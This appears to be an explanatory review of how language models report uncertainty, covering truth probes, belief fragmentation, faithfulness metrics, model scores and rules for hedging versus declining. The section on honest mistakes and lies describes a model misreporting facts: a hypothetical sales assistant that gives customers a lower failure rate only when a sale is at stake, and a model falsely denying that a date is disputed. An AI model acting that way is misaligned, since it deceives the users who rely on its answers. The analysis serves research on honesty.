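When the probe and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. The probe's answer should be used only if the probe is right in more than half of such disagreements, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is. On the logic test, Qwen3-4B was right 93.2% of the time and its probe 95.0%. The probe was right on 52 of the 82 items that the model got wrong, so, given those accuracies, it was wrong on about 30 that the model got right. Following the probe in every disagreement would therefore correct 52 answers and make about 30 correct ones wrong. That is worth doing, but the probe is right in only 63% of disagreements, well below its overall accuracy of 95%.

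Before relying on a probe, a developer should also try simpler alternatives: adjusting the threshold, asking the model whether its answer is true, and letting it reason before it answers. If one of these works equally well, the developer doesn't need to read the activations. If the probe still does better, the developer should check the cases where it disagrees with the model's answer, using questions like those expected in use, including negated questions and ones where a commonly associated answer is wrong.

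A probe is least reliable on disputed facts, because somebody had to decide which answers to label as true. If the training labels accept only 25 December 1642 as Newton's birthday, a probe may learn to reject 4 January 1643, which is also correct. On an open question, a probe that rejects the model's answer doesn't supply a better one.

A probe can still be useful as an alarm. Basu and colleagues suggest using one to flag messages for a person to review, instead of trying to correct the model's reply. About 6% of the real patient messages in their study were hazards. At that rate, a probe that caught 95% of hazards and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages would raise about four false alarms for every five real ones. A clinic could easily accept that many false alarms, even if it would never let the probe overrule the model automatically.

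## Which belief an honest model should report

An honest person says what they believe. It is less clear what honesty requires of a language model that holds two inconsistent accounts of the same fact. The difficulty fits into a short argument:

1. Being honest means saying what you believe.
2. A model with an internal conflict has no single belief about the fact.
3. So honesty doesn't tell the model what to say.

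If this were right, a model could give either 1817 or 1818 as Frederick Douglass's birth year with full confidence, and both answers would be equally honest.

The definition of honesty is too narrow, though, because someone torn between two dates can honestly say so, and would mislead people by confidently naming one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines honesty more broadly, so that an honest model accurately represents what it knows and how sure it is. A model with inconsistent knowledge can meet that standard by reporting the inconsistency. But we still need to decide what counts as the model's state, and whether "belief" is a good word for it.

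### Whether a model has beliefs at all

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that a language model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they came to track the truth about many things along the way. Some sceptics argue that a model can't believe anything because all it does is predict text, but the paper replies that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it.

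They leave open whether models really do this, and propose four standards for calling something inside a model a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about facts the model should know.
- Coherence: it is logically consistent, and stays the same when someone rephrases the statement.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it when choosing what to write.

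A model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because many other properties coincide with truth on the settled facts that researchers use for testing. One such property is being both true and believed by most Westerners. Coherence isn't enough either, since a set of widely held opinions can also be coherent.

A model that is inconsistent about a fact fails the coherence standard for that fact. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine extracting very different beliefs for "Seven is larger than two" and a reworded version of it, and ask, "What does the LLM really believe?" However, a model could be coherent about thousands of facts and inconsistent about one. It would then make sense to say it has beliefs in general and ask how to describe the exception. If a model failed the standards everywhere, "honest" might be the wrong word for it, but users would still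 need its confident answers to be more stable than its hesitant ones.

### One believer with two maps

Philosophers have long known that people can have inconsistent beliefs without being confused all the time. In *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis (1982) recalled that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, each of them consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations, so he never believed all three things together.

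Lewis meant this to apply to data banks and encyclopedias as well as people. He was responding partly to Nuel Belnap, who had studied how to stop inconsistencies from spreading through a question-answering computer's data.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, compares a fragmented believer to someone with an atlas, who uses one map on Nassau Street and another on the train. An atlas explains Lewis's behaviour better than a single inconsistent map would, because someone who believed in a geometrically impossible town should act strangely everywhere in it, while Lewis acted sensibly on one consistent map at a time. A fragmented believer also doesn't have to waver. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, allows that a person "might, at the same time, be in two stable belief states".

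Egan's other examples include Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but answers "Yes, of course" when asked if it was Gretl. GPT-5.4 was likewise better at recognising basketball scores than at recalling them.

A model with no single belief may still have beliefs, and Lewis offers two ways to report them. We can count something as believed if at least one fragment supports it, or only if every fragment does. Suppose a model has one fragment with 1817 as Douglass's birth year and another with 1818. If one fragment is enough, the model believes each year separately, but it doesn't believe that he was born in both. If every fragment has to agree, it believes neither year, but it still believes that he was born in 1817 or 1818, because each year implies that. Both fragments therefore support the answer "1817 or 1818", which is short enough to use.

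Lewis also warns against drawing conclusions from a mixture of fragments. Suppose one account has Douglass born in 1817 and dying at 78, and the other has him born in 1818 and dying at 77. Both put his death in 1895. A model that combined the birth year of 1817 with the age of 77 would conclude that he died in 1894, which neither account supports.

Sometimes both conflicting beliefs are wrong. Lewis eventually concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest, so neither of his fragments had the direction right. A vote between them could not have produced that answer. Egan adds that it is sometimes better to stay fragmented, because keeping unreliable beliefs separate stops them from affecting everything else. Forcing a model's answers to agree has a similar risk, as training OLMo-2 for consistency across languages also made it consistently wrong about more facts.

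Egan points out that if every situation can have its own fragment, we can "explain" any behaviour by inventing a belief to match it. One odd answer to one paraphrase is therefore poor evidence of a fragment. It would be more reasonable to say that a model has a German fragment if its answers to several German wordings of a question agree with each other and let us predict its answer to a new wording.

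Some failures don't involve divided beliefs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reinterprets Stalnaker's example of a machine with two components, each of which detects whether a different number is odd or even. Together they have enough information to settle whether the sum is odd, but the machine can't act on it until someone connects a third component. The machine is limited by its processing, not by any inconsistency.

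Llama 2 may have had a problem of this kind when its middle layers arrived at "Ottawa" and it then printed the Chinese name for Toronto. The model would be wrong to report that accounts differ on Canada's capital. A model should present two answers as rival accounts only if there is some evidence that it learned both.

### Four candidates

Suppose a model answers A in 95% of samples when asked in English, and an incompatible B in 95% of samples when asked in German. Saul Kripke's puzzle about Pierre has the same structure. Pierre grows up in France and concludes from what he hears that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to London without realising that it is the same city, and decides that it is not pretty. The puzzle is whether he believes that London is pretty. In a separate essay, Lewis argues that the puzzle refutes a simple analysis of sentences about belief. We can fully describe Pierre's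 state, or the model's, without answering that question. But Pierre can't notice his conflict until he learns that the two names refer to one city, whereas a model can often translate the names and compare its answers.

The table compares this model with one that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time in every wording and language.

| What the model reports | Sure of A in English, sure of B in German | 60% A and 40% B however it is asked |
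|---|---|---|
| The answer it would give now | A in English, B in German | A or B, by chance |
| The answer distribution for this wording | Almost certainly A in English, almost certainly B in German | Probably A |
| The distribution pooled over wordings and languages | A and B equally likely | Probably A |
| The best internal signal | Depends on the probe | Depends on the probe |

A model that reports only the answer it would give now is sincere in the limited sense that it isn't hiding a different answer it favors. But the user doesn't learn how easily the answer could have been different. Two people could ask the 60–40 model the same question and get opposite answers, both stated as fact.

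Reporting the answer distribution for the current wording solves that problem, but leaves the English and German users confidently contradicting each other.

Pooling a model's answers across languages reveals where they disagree, but the result depends on which languages and wordings are included and how they are weighted. Suppose a model always gives the correct founding year of an Indian organisation in Hindi, but always gives the same wrong year in eleven other languages. With equal weights, the pooled distribution gives the wrong year a probability of 92%. Pooling can also create a conflict where there is none, for example by mixing the emergency numbers for Germany and the United States.

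When a model gives different answers in two languages, reporting the disagreement is more useful than reporting its average confidence. A pooled figure of 50% doesn't show whether the model is unsure in both languages or sure of a different answer in each. If the model reports that it answers A in English and B in German, the user knows to look at sources in both languages.

An internal signal might be closer to the truth, but calling it the model's belief is harder to justify. If a probe classifies A as true in English and B as true in German, it has only reproduced the conflict. If it classifies A as true in both, it may have found what the model takes to be true, or it may have learned what most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein also exclude disputed questions, such as whether string theory is correct, from tests of accuracy, and internal conflict may be most likely on those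 questions.

The signal also has to be one the model uses when it answers. In Gemma-2-9B, the features that most influenced a truth probe were mostly different from those that most influenced the model's answers. A probe like that could still help users as an external check if it were more accurate than the model, but replacing the model's answers with the probe's would improve the system's accuracy without making it more honest.

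### The case for reporting the answer distribution

Yona and colleagues argue that a model should report its answer distribution, because it can do so even when it can't determine whether its answer is true. They define a model's intrinsic confidence in an answer as the share of its other sampled answers that don't contradict it, and decisiveness as how certain the answer sounds to a reader. A response is faithful when the two match, so if four in ten of the other samples contradict an answer, the model should sound about 60% sure of it.

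A model's intrinsic confidence depends only on its parameters and the prompt, so the model could in principle learn to detect it and word its answers to match. Telling true answers from false ones is harder, because the model may contain nothing that distinguishes them. Some researchers expect better probes to find such a signal, and there is evidence that models encode some facts that they don't express. Yona and colleagues doubt that a single representation of truth covers every obscure fact.

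They also show that a model that reduces errors by declining to answer can lose many correct answers. In their simulation, a model with well-calibrated confidence was wrong 25% of the time. To get wrong answers down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Its confidence scores separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. They report that published figures for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85, the model would still lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

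When a model is unsure, hedging loses much less correct information than declining to answer. If 60% of a group of answers are right, declining to give any of them withholds the correct 60%. Adding "probably" to each lets the model share the correct answers while warning the user that any given answer may be wrong. For this reason, Yona and colleagues propose using "hallucination" only for errors that a model states confidently.

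This is a good argument for reporting uncertainty, but not for measuring it on only one wording. The distribution pooled across wordings can also be measured without knowing the truth, since it depends only on the model and a chosen set of prompts. The main drawback is that pooling requires more sampling, because ten samples of each of five wordings means 50 answers instead of ten.

A faithful report on one wording can also mislead. Yona and colleagues want "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, but they measure this by repeating the same question. Most people would expect "asked again" to include being asked in other words or in German. In the hard case, the model is 95% confident of A in English and of B in German. At most one answer is right, so the model is right at most half the time across the two languages, and we can tell that it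 is overconfident without knowing which answer is true.

How much this matters depends on how common such cases are. Piratla and colleagues found little stable disagreement between languages, so models are probably rarely sure of opposite answers in two widely used languages. But rewording a question within one language can cause the same conflict. Yona and colleagues limit their argument to questions with clear answers, which excludes contested claims, a likely source of internal conflict.

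A single confidence figure isn't enough, because a model may be unsure for different reasons. A model should distinguish an ambiguous question from a fact it can't recall, and word its hedge accordingly. Conflicting knowledge needs its own wording too. Two models with the same answer distribution could say "I think it was 1818" and "I have learned both 1817 and 1818", but only the second answer gives the user both years to check.

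### Honest mistakes, unreported conflicts and lies

Suppose a model says Douglass was born in 1816, no matter how or in what language it is asked. Yona and colleagues call an error like this an "honest mistake", because the model is confident and its words reflect that. The model needs better information rather than more careful wording, since nothing in its answers suggests a problem.

By their definition, the wrong answer, whether English or German, is also an honest mistake, because the model rarely contradicts it when asked the same question again in the same language. This stretches the term, since the model does give a contrary answer in the other language. It is clearer to call this an unreported conflict.

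A model that doesn't report a conflict in its knowledge is usually more like an absent-minded person than a liar. Egan describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut, and who then went upstairs to check email on a computer that ran on the same power. The friend knew how power cuts work but didn't use that knowledge at the right moment. Likewise, when a model answers A in English, there may be nothing active in its computation that points to the conflicting answer, B.

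The omission is more serious if the model's written reasoning mentions both answers and its reply presents one as undisputed. Denying a conflict is also worse than leaving it out. Qwen3.5-4B claimed that no reputable source disputed the date of Marilyn Monroe's death, which would give a user a reason not to check. Even this denial doesn't prove that the model lied, because the other date may never have come up in that run.

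A model lies only if it relies on B while asserting A in order to make someone believe A. A confident probe that contradicts a confident answer doesn't prove that the model is doing this. Liu and colleagues labelled that pattern "deception", but they describe it as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

Egan adapts a case of Stalnaker's in which Ron plays expert chess but sincerely gives his classmates terrible advice. One set of beliefs guides his moves while another guides what he says. Similarly, a model could use the right figure in a calculation but state the wrong one in its explanation, without intending to mislead anyone.

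An answer that changes with what the model stands to gain would be better evidence of a lie. Suppose a model working as a sales assistant uses a product's correct failure rate to plan repairs and gives that rate to engineers who ask. If it gives customers a lower rate only when a sale depends on the answer, and does so however they word the question, inconsistent knowledge is a poor explanation for the difference.

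## Measuring confidence and whether words match it

Testing whether a model reports its uncertainty honestly requires measuring both how confident the model is and how confident it sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a way to measure both and score how well they match. Their faithfulness score differs from the two older measures of confidence, calibration and discrimination, and a model can do well on one of the three and badly on the others.

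### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

A model's confidence figures are calibrated if they match the share of its answers that prove correct, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n(b) / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, and the accuracy and confidence are averages for the bin. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

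Discrimination is how well confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the AUROC, as they do for probes. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. For each claim in a response, it compares decisiveness with intrinsic confidence:

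faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

To estimate intrinsic confidence, Yona and colleagues sampled 20 more answers to each question. To estimate decisiveness, they had another language model judge, from the response's wording alone, how probable a reader would think the claim is.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. On five questions, its other samples never contradict its answer, so its intrinsic confidence is 100%, and four of those answers are right. On the other five, its intrinsic confidence is 40%, and two answers are right. The table shows scores for several ways of stating confidence in these ten answers.

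| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 100% for every answer | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Its intrinsic confidence (100% or 40%) | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Half its intrinsic confidence (50% or 20%) | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 100% for right answers, 0% for wrong ones | 0 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Always saying 60% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Yona and colleagues use this case in their later paper on hallucinations to show that calibration doesn't imply discrimination. Halving every confidence figure keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.71 while the other two scores get worse.

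The last row shows what a system might achieve by checking every answer against a reliable encyclopedia. Such a system would be ideal for users, but it scores only 0.66 on faithfulness because it expresses complete certainty in two right answers that the model usually contradicts and rejects a wrong answer that the model never contradicts. A model that states its intrinsic confidence is perfectly faithful, but it gives that same wrong answer with complete certainty.

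### Obtaining a confidence figure

The confidence measure that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Researchers usually average over the tokens, since otherwise a long answer would score lower just for being long. This measures confidence in a particular wording rather than in a fact. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that give 1818 as Frederick Douglass's birth year, but divide it between "1818" and "He was born in 1818".

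Another method that takes little compute is to ask the model for a percentage. But the percentage is also text that the model generates, so the model may output 90% just because it often outputs that number.

Measuring agreement between samples avoids both problems by comparing what the answers mean. Semantic entropy does this too by applying the entropy formula given earlier to groups of samples with the same meaning. Suppose that of ten samples, three are "1818", three are "He was born in 1818" and four are "1817". Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.57 bits. Grouping them by meaning leaves two answers, with shares of 60% and 40%, and lowers the entropy to 0.97 bits.

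Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so in this example it is 0.97 bits whichever year the model gives. Intrinsic confidence is calculated for a particular answer, and is about 60% for 1818 and 40% for 1817. Both measures also depend on a judge, usually another model, to decide which answers conflict. If the judge treats Newton's two birth dates as contradictory, a model that has learned both will look unsure.

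Pooling the samples over several wordings or languages, as described earlier, also shows how much of the uncertainty lies between versions of the question.

| Method | Cost | Conflicts it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost nothing, but many commercial services hide the scores | Rival answers that appear only in other wordings or languages |
| Stated percentage | A few extra tokens | Any conflict that doesn't affect the number the model writes |
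| Agreement between samples | 10–20 more answers, and a judge to compare them | Rival answers that appear only in other wordings or languages, and rare ones |
| Semantic entropy | About 10 answers, and a judge to group them | The same as for agreement |
| Pooling | 10 or more answers for every wording or language, and checked translations | Rival answers that appear only in versions left out |

Small samples often miss rare answers. If a model gives a conflicting date 5% of the time, that date will be absent from 60% of ten-answer samples and 36% of twenty-answer samples.

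### Errors that never vary

The model that always gives 1816 as Douglass's birth year has an intrinsic confidence of 100% and a semantic entropy of 0 bits, and pooling changes neither figure. A date it knows would produce the same figures, so no measure based only on the answer distribution can distinguish the two cases, however many samples it uses.

Consistent errors also limit how well any agreement measure can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 30% of a model's errors are completely consistent and all its right answers are too. At best, the measure scores the other 70% of errors below every right answer. The consistent errors tie with the right answers, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If some right answers vary between samples, the limit is lower.

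Token probability usually misses these errors as well, because a model that always gives 1816 must give it a probability close to 1. A stated percentage or a probe could in principle do better, because the model may have learned, for example, that it is often wrong about the birth years of people born into slavery, whose births often went unrecorded. If those measures also miss the error, somebody has to check a source.

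### The discrimination gap

Yona and colleagues collected AUROCs for factual questions, which were mostly 0.70–0.85. At that level, filtering out errors also removes many correct answers. In one study they cite, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Another found only 0.68–0.72 when GPT-4o mini wrote biographies, which are full of obscure facts.

In one simulation, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of correct answers. The simulation used 25,000 generated confidence scores, which tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones but overlapped heavily. The scores were then adjusted until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor discrimination between right and wrong answers would alone explain the loss.

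The 5% in this result is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. After the cut, the model answers 36% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong. To reduce that share to 5%, the model would have to discard about 97% of its correct answers under the simulation's formulas, although that figure depends heavily on how many wrong answers get scores very close to the maximum.

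Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They converted each model's hedges into numbers and compared these with stated percentages and semantic entropy. The table shows the AUROC, then the calibration error, on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. For the hedging results, the prompt told the models to hedge when unsure. A dash means the paper gives no result.

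| | Hedges | Stated percentage | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.43 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.81 / 0.34 | 0.81 / 0.29 | 0.73 / 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 / 0.20 | 0.49 / 0.49 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.22 |

No method worked best for every model. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges separated right answers from wrong ones well, while its confidence percentages were no better than chance. GPT-5's percentages were fairly informative, but its hedges were almost useless, so its percentages contained information about its reliability that its wording didn't.

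For each of the ten models in Tao and colleagues' main comparison, the best method had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.84. That is close to the range Yona and colleagues found, even though Tao and colleagues credited sensible refusals by treating a refusal as an answer with zero confidence. All these figures date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Scoring faithfulness across many questions

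Averaging faithfulness over a whole test can flatter a model that never hedges. If its intrinsic confidence averages 90% and it always sounds certain, it scores 0.9 without adapting its words to anything. For this reason, Yona and colleagues introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the answers into ten equal ranges of intrinsic confidence, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and average the faithfulness within each range. The score is the average of those ten figures:

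cMFG = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀) / 10

Every level of confidence now counts equally, however often it occurs. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.05 in the lowest range and 0.95 in the highest, for a cMFG of 0.5. The paper treats 0.5 as the score for a model whose words are unrelated to its confidence, and later papers have repeated this.

But a model can score above 0.5 even if its words don't track its confidence. If it says "it's about 50–50" after every answer, the gap between its words and its confidence averages 0.25, so its cMFG is 0.75. A model that chose its decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. A score of 0.7 could therefore come from hedging that loosely follows the model's confidence or from hedging that ignores it. To tell which, a researcher also has to check whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

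In the 2024 results, none of the GPT and Gemini models tested hedged when given an ordinary prompt, and they scored 0.52–0.57. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on questions about obscure people and works. However, its decisiveness correlated only weakly with its confidence, and it often hedged when it was confident and sounded certain when it wasn't.

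Empty ranges cause another problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model's confidence never falls below 60%, six of the ten ranges contain no answers. Researchers then have to fill those ranges with an arbitrary value. If they use 0.5, even a perfectly faithful model gets a cMFG of only 0.70.

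The revised score, cMFG*, covers only the range of confidence the model uses. It divides the answers into groups of equal size and weights each group by the width of the confidence range it spans. This avoids the problem of ranges with no answers, but it changes what counts as a poor score. A model that always sounds certain, and whose confidence ranges from 60% to 100%, gets 0.8 on cMFG*. Readers therefore need to know the model's confidence range to judge whether 0.8 is a good score.

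### Scores for recent models

Liu and colleagues tested three commercial models on ten datasets, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Their prompt encouraged the models to hedge when unsure.

| | cMFG, all datasets | cMFG*, all datasets | cMFG*, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

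Even with the prompt's encouragement, all these scores are below the 0.75 that a model would get by calling everything 50–50. If GPT-5's confidence covered the whole range, it would get about the same score on SimpleQA by always sounding certain. This fits the finding that its hedges on those questions carried little information. Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than Gemini 3 Flash on one measure and worse on the other, probably because its confidence covers a narrower range. Training has raised the cMFG* of small open models above 0.8.

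Reasoning models write out their working at length, and users may take its tone as a sign of how sure the model is. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, therefore scored each step of the working rather than only the final answer. They estimated confidence from token probabilities, from a calculation that also uses the model's activations, and by regenerating each step ten times to see whether the new versions agreed with it.

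The average cMFG* for the two main models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and the larger QwQ-32B, was 0.76–0.78 when confidence was measured from token probabilities and 0.66–0.67 when it was measured by regenerating steps. Across all the models and prompts, the correlation between how decisive a piece of reasoning sounded and the model's confidence was 0.63 with token probabilities and 0.10 with regenerated steps. The higher cMFG* scores are hard to interpret because the team had to rescale the token figures to fit between 0 and 1, and a different scale would have changed the gap between confidence and decisiveness.

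Training models to reason at length made them sound less sure without making them less confident. After Llama-3.1-8B trained on examples of long reasoning, its decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its confidence, measured using its activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89, and its cMFG* fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Its reasoning contained more hesitation and self-correction after training, which may help a model find mistakes but can mislead a reader about how sure it is. Prompting the reasoning models to hedge honestly barely changed their average cMFG*.

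### What a hedge means to a reader

Faithfulness scores rely on converting words into numbers, and readers disagree about the conversion. Gani and colleagues gave models a list that assigns 92% to "almost certain", 75% to "we believe", 69% to "probably", 51% to "about even" and 21% to "unlikely". But Tao and colleagues suggest that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%.

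Their data show how hard it is to get consistent readings. They collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences from online workers, five for each sentence, then discarded any rating too far from the average for that level of confidence, which left only about a quarter. Some of the discarded ratings were plainly careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer, so the share discarded overstates how much readers really disagreed. But the filtering also removed ratings from readers who sincerely understood a phrase differently.

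Averaging readers' interpretations of a phrase can hide how much they disagree. Suppose a model is 60% confident and picks a phrase that half its readers take to mean 40% and the other half 80%. The average reading is 60%, so the answer gets a perfect faithfulness score, even though every reader's estimate is off by 20 points.

The language models that score decisiveness make errors too. Gani and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings and found a typical error of about 14 points on short answers and 19 on longer text. With a 14-point error, even a perfectly faithful model would score only about 0.9.

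A model's hedges could still be useful if each had a consistent meaning for that model. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, regular users of the model could learn to read the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this by calculating the average intrinsic confidence that went with each hedge in 13 models and 11 datasets. They treated the absence of a hedge as a category too.

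The meanings of hedges shifted from one kind of question to another. When Liu and Cohan used these averages to predict GPT-5's confidence in new sentences, the error was 11 points with averages from the same dataset and 26 points with averages from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 8 and 12 points. But it used all its hedges at similar levels of confidence, so readers could learn little about its confidence from which hedge it chose.

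Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. With unhedged sentences excluded, the average correlation between the rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B. A user of these models can therefore learn more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, the hedges became even harder to tell apart by confidence in all four.

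## Choosing to answer, hedge, state the conflict, check or decline

A model that can estimate its confidence in an answer still has to decide how to respond. It can assert its best answer, hedge, give both candidate answers, look the fact up, ask the user or decline. The right choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much a mistake would harm the person relying on it. AI companies have published rules for responding under uncertainty in general, but these offer little guidance on inconsistent knowledge.

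### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It also asks them to be more explicit about their uncertainty when they are less sure, and when a wrong answer could do more harm.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. One example involves MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a program calculates from text. The hash of "hello" appears on many web pages, so a model may have memorised it. If the model gives the right hash but adds "If I remember correctly", OpenAI counts the hedge as a minor fault. A model is unlikely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin",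 so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a program that can calculate it.

By default, OpenAI wants models to express doubt in ordinary words, such as "I think" or "It might be", and to give percentages only when asked. This suits conversation, but it can leave out information about how likely an answer is to be right. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's percentages separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its verbal hedges did.

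The same document lists five causes of uncertainty: limited knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, questions that nobody can settle, and predictions. Inconsistent knowledge is not on the list. The closest rule is in the section on sycophancy, where OpenAI says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases an objective question. A model that gives Frederick Douglass's birth year as 1817 in one wording and 1818 in another breaks this rule, even if sycophancy isn't the cause. But the rule doesn't cover what the model should do when it notices the conflict.

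OpenAI's rule against lying also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Suppose a model's reasoning turns up two birth years for Douglass. Leaving one out would break the rule if the user was about to have the other engraved on a plaque, but not if the user only wanted to know which century he was born in.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger rewrite around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about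 what the model is unsure of. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) rely more on judgement than on rules in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document. They want the company's model, Claude, to be honest, but they also reject help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt", and see excessive caution as a real harm.

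Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, found that compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their test had 596 prompts covering 225 points, an average of fewer than three per point, so it is weak evidence of how well models follow any single rule. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, including its own.

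### Turning the ranking into a rule

OpenAI's ranking doesn't show when a model should hedge, because it gives only the order of the outcomes and not how far apart they are. To get a usable rule, we can give each outcome a payoff. These numbers are only illustrative:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.6 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.4 |
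| Confident wrong answer | −2 |

If p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, the average payoffs are

assert: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

hedge: 0.6p − 0.4(1 − p) = p − 0.4

decline: 0

A model does best by declining when p is below 40%, hedging when p is between 40% and 80%, and asserting when p is above 80%.

The upper threshold depends on the harm a confident error would do. If the penalty for such an error is C, asserting is best when p is above 1 − 0.4/C, so doubling the penalty halves the acceptable chance of error. For a question about a drug dose, the penalty might be 8 instead of 2, and the model should be 95% sure before it answers without hedging.

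How the model measures its confidence can change what it should do. In the earlier example, the model's confidence was 0.9 from the first wording alone and 0.63 from all three wordings pooled. If the penalty for a wrong assertion is 2, the model should assert the answer at 0.9 but hedge at 0.63. If the true chance of being right is 0.63, asserting scores −0.11 on average and hedging scores 0.23. With a penalty of 8, the model should hedge at either confidence, so measuring only one wording would do less harm.

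The rule depends on the probability that an answer is right, which may differ from the share of samples that agree with it. In the ten-question example used to compare measures of confidence, the answers that the model never contradicted had an intrinsic confidence of 100% but were right only 80% of the time, which puts them exactly on the threshold for assertion. Before using the rule, a developer should therefore test the model on questions with known answers to see how often it is right at each level of agreement. The developer should test each kind of question separately, since a model that is reliable about capitals may not be reliable about birth years.

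### Is it safer to decline?

A model that declines whenever it is unsure avoids some wrong answers but also withholds many right ones. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, declining loses 52% of the right answers. The table applies the payoffs to that simulation and gives the average per question.

| Policy | Confident error costs 2 | Confident error costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Assert every answer | 0.25 | −1.25 |
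| Assert the surest answers, decline the rest | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Hedge every answer | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Assert the surest answers, hedge the rest | 0.41 | 0.11 |

When the penalty for a confident error is 2, withholding some answers is hardly better than asserting all of them. Hedging those answers instead is much better, because about two-thirds of them are right. When the penalty is 8, the model should hedge even its surest answers, because only 88% of them are right and asserting them would require 95%.

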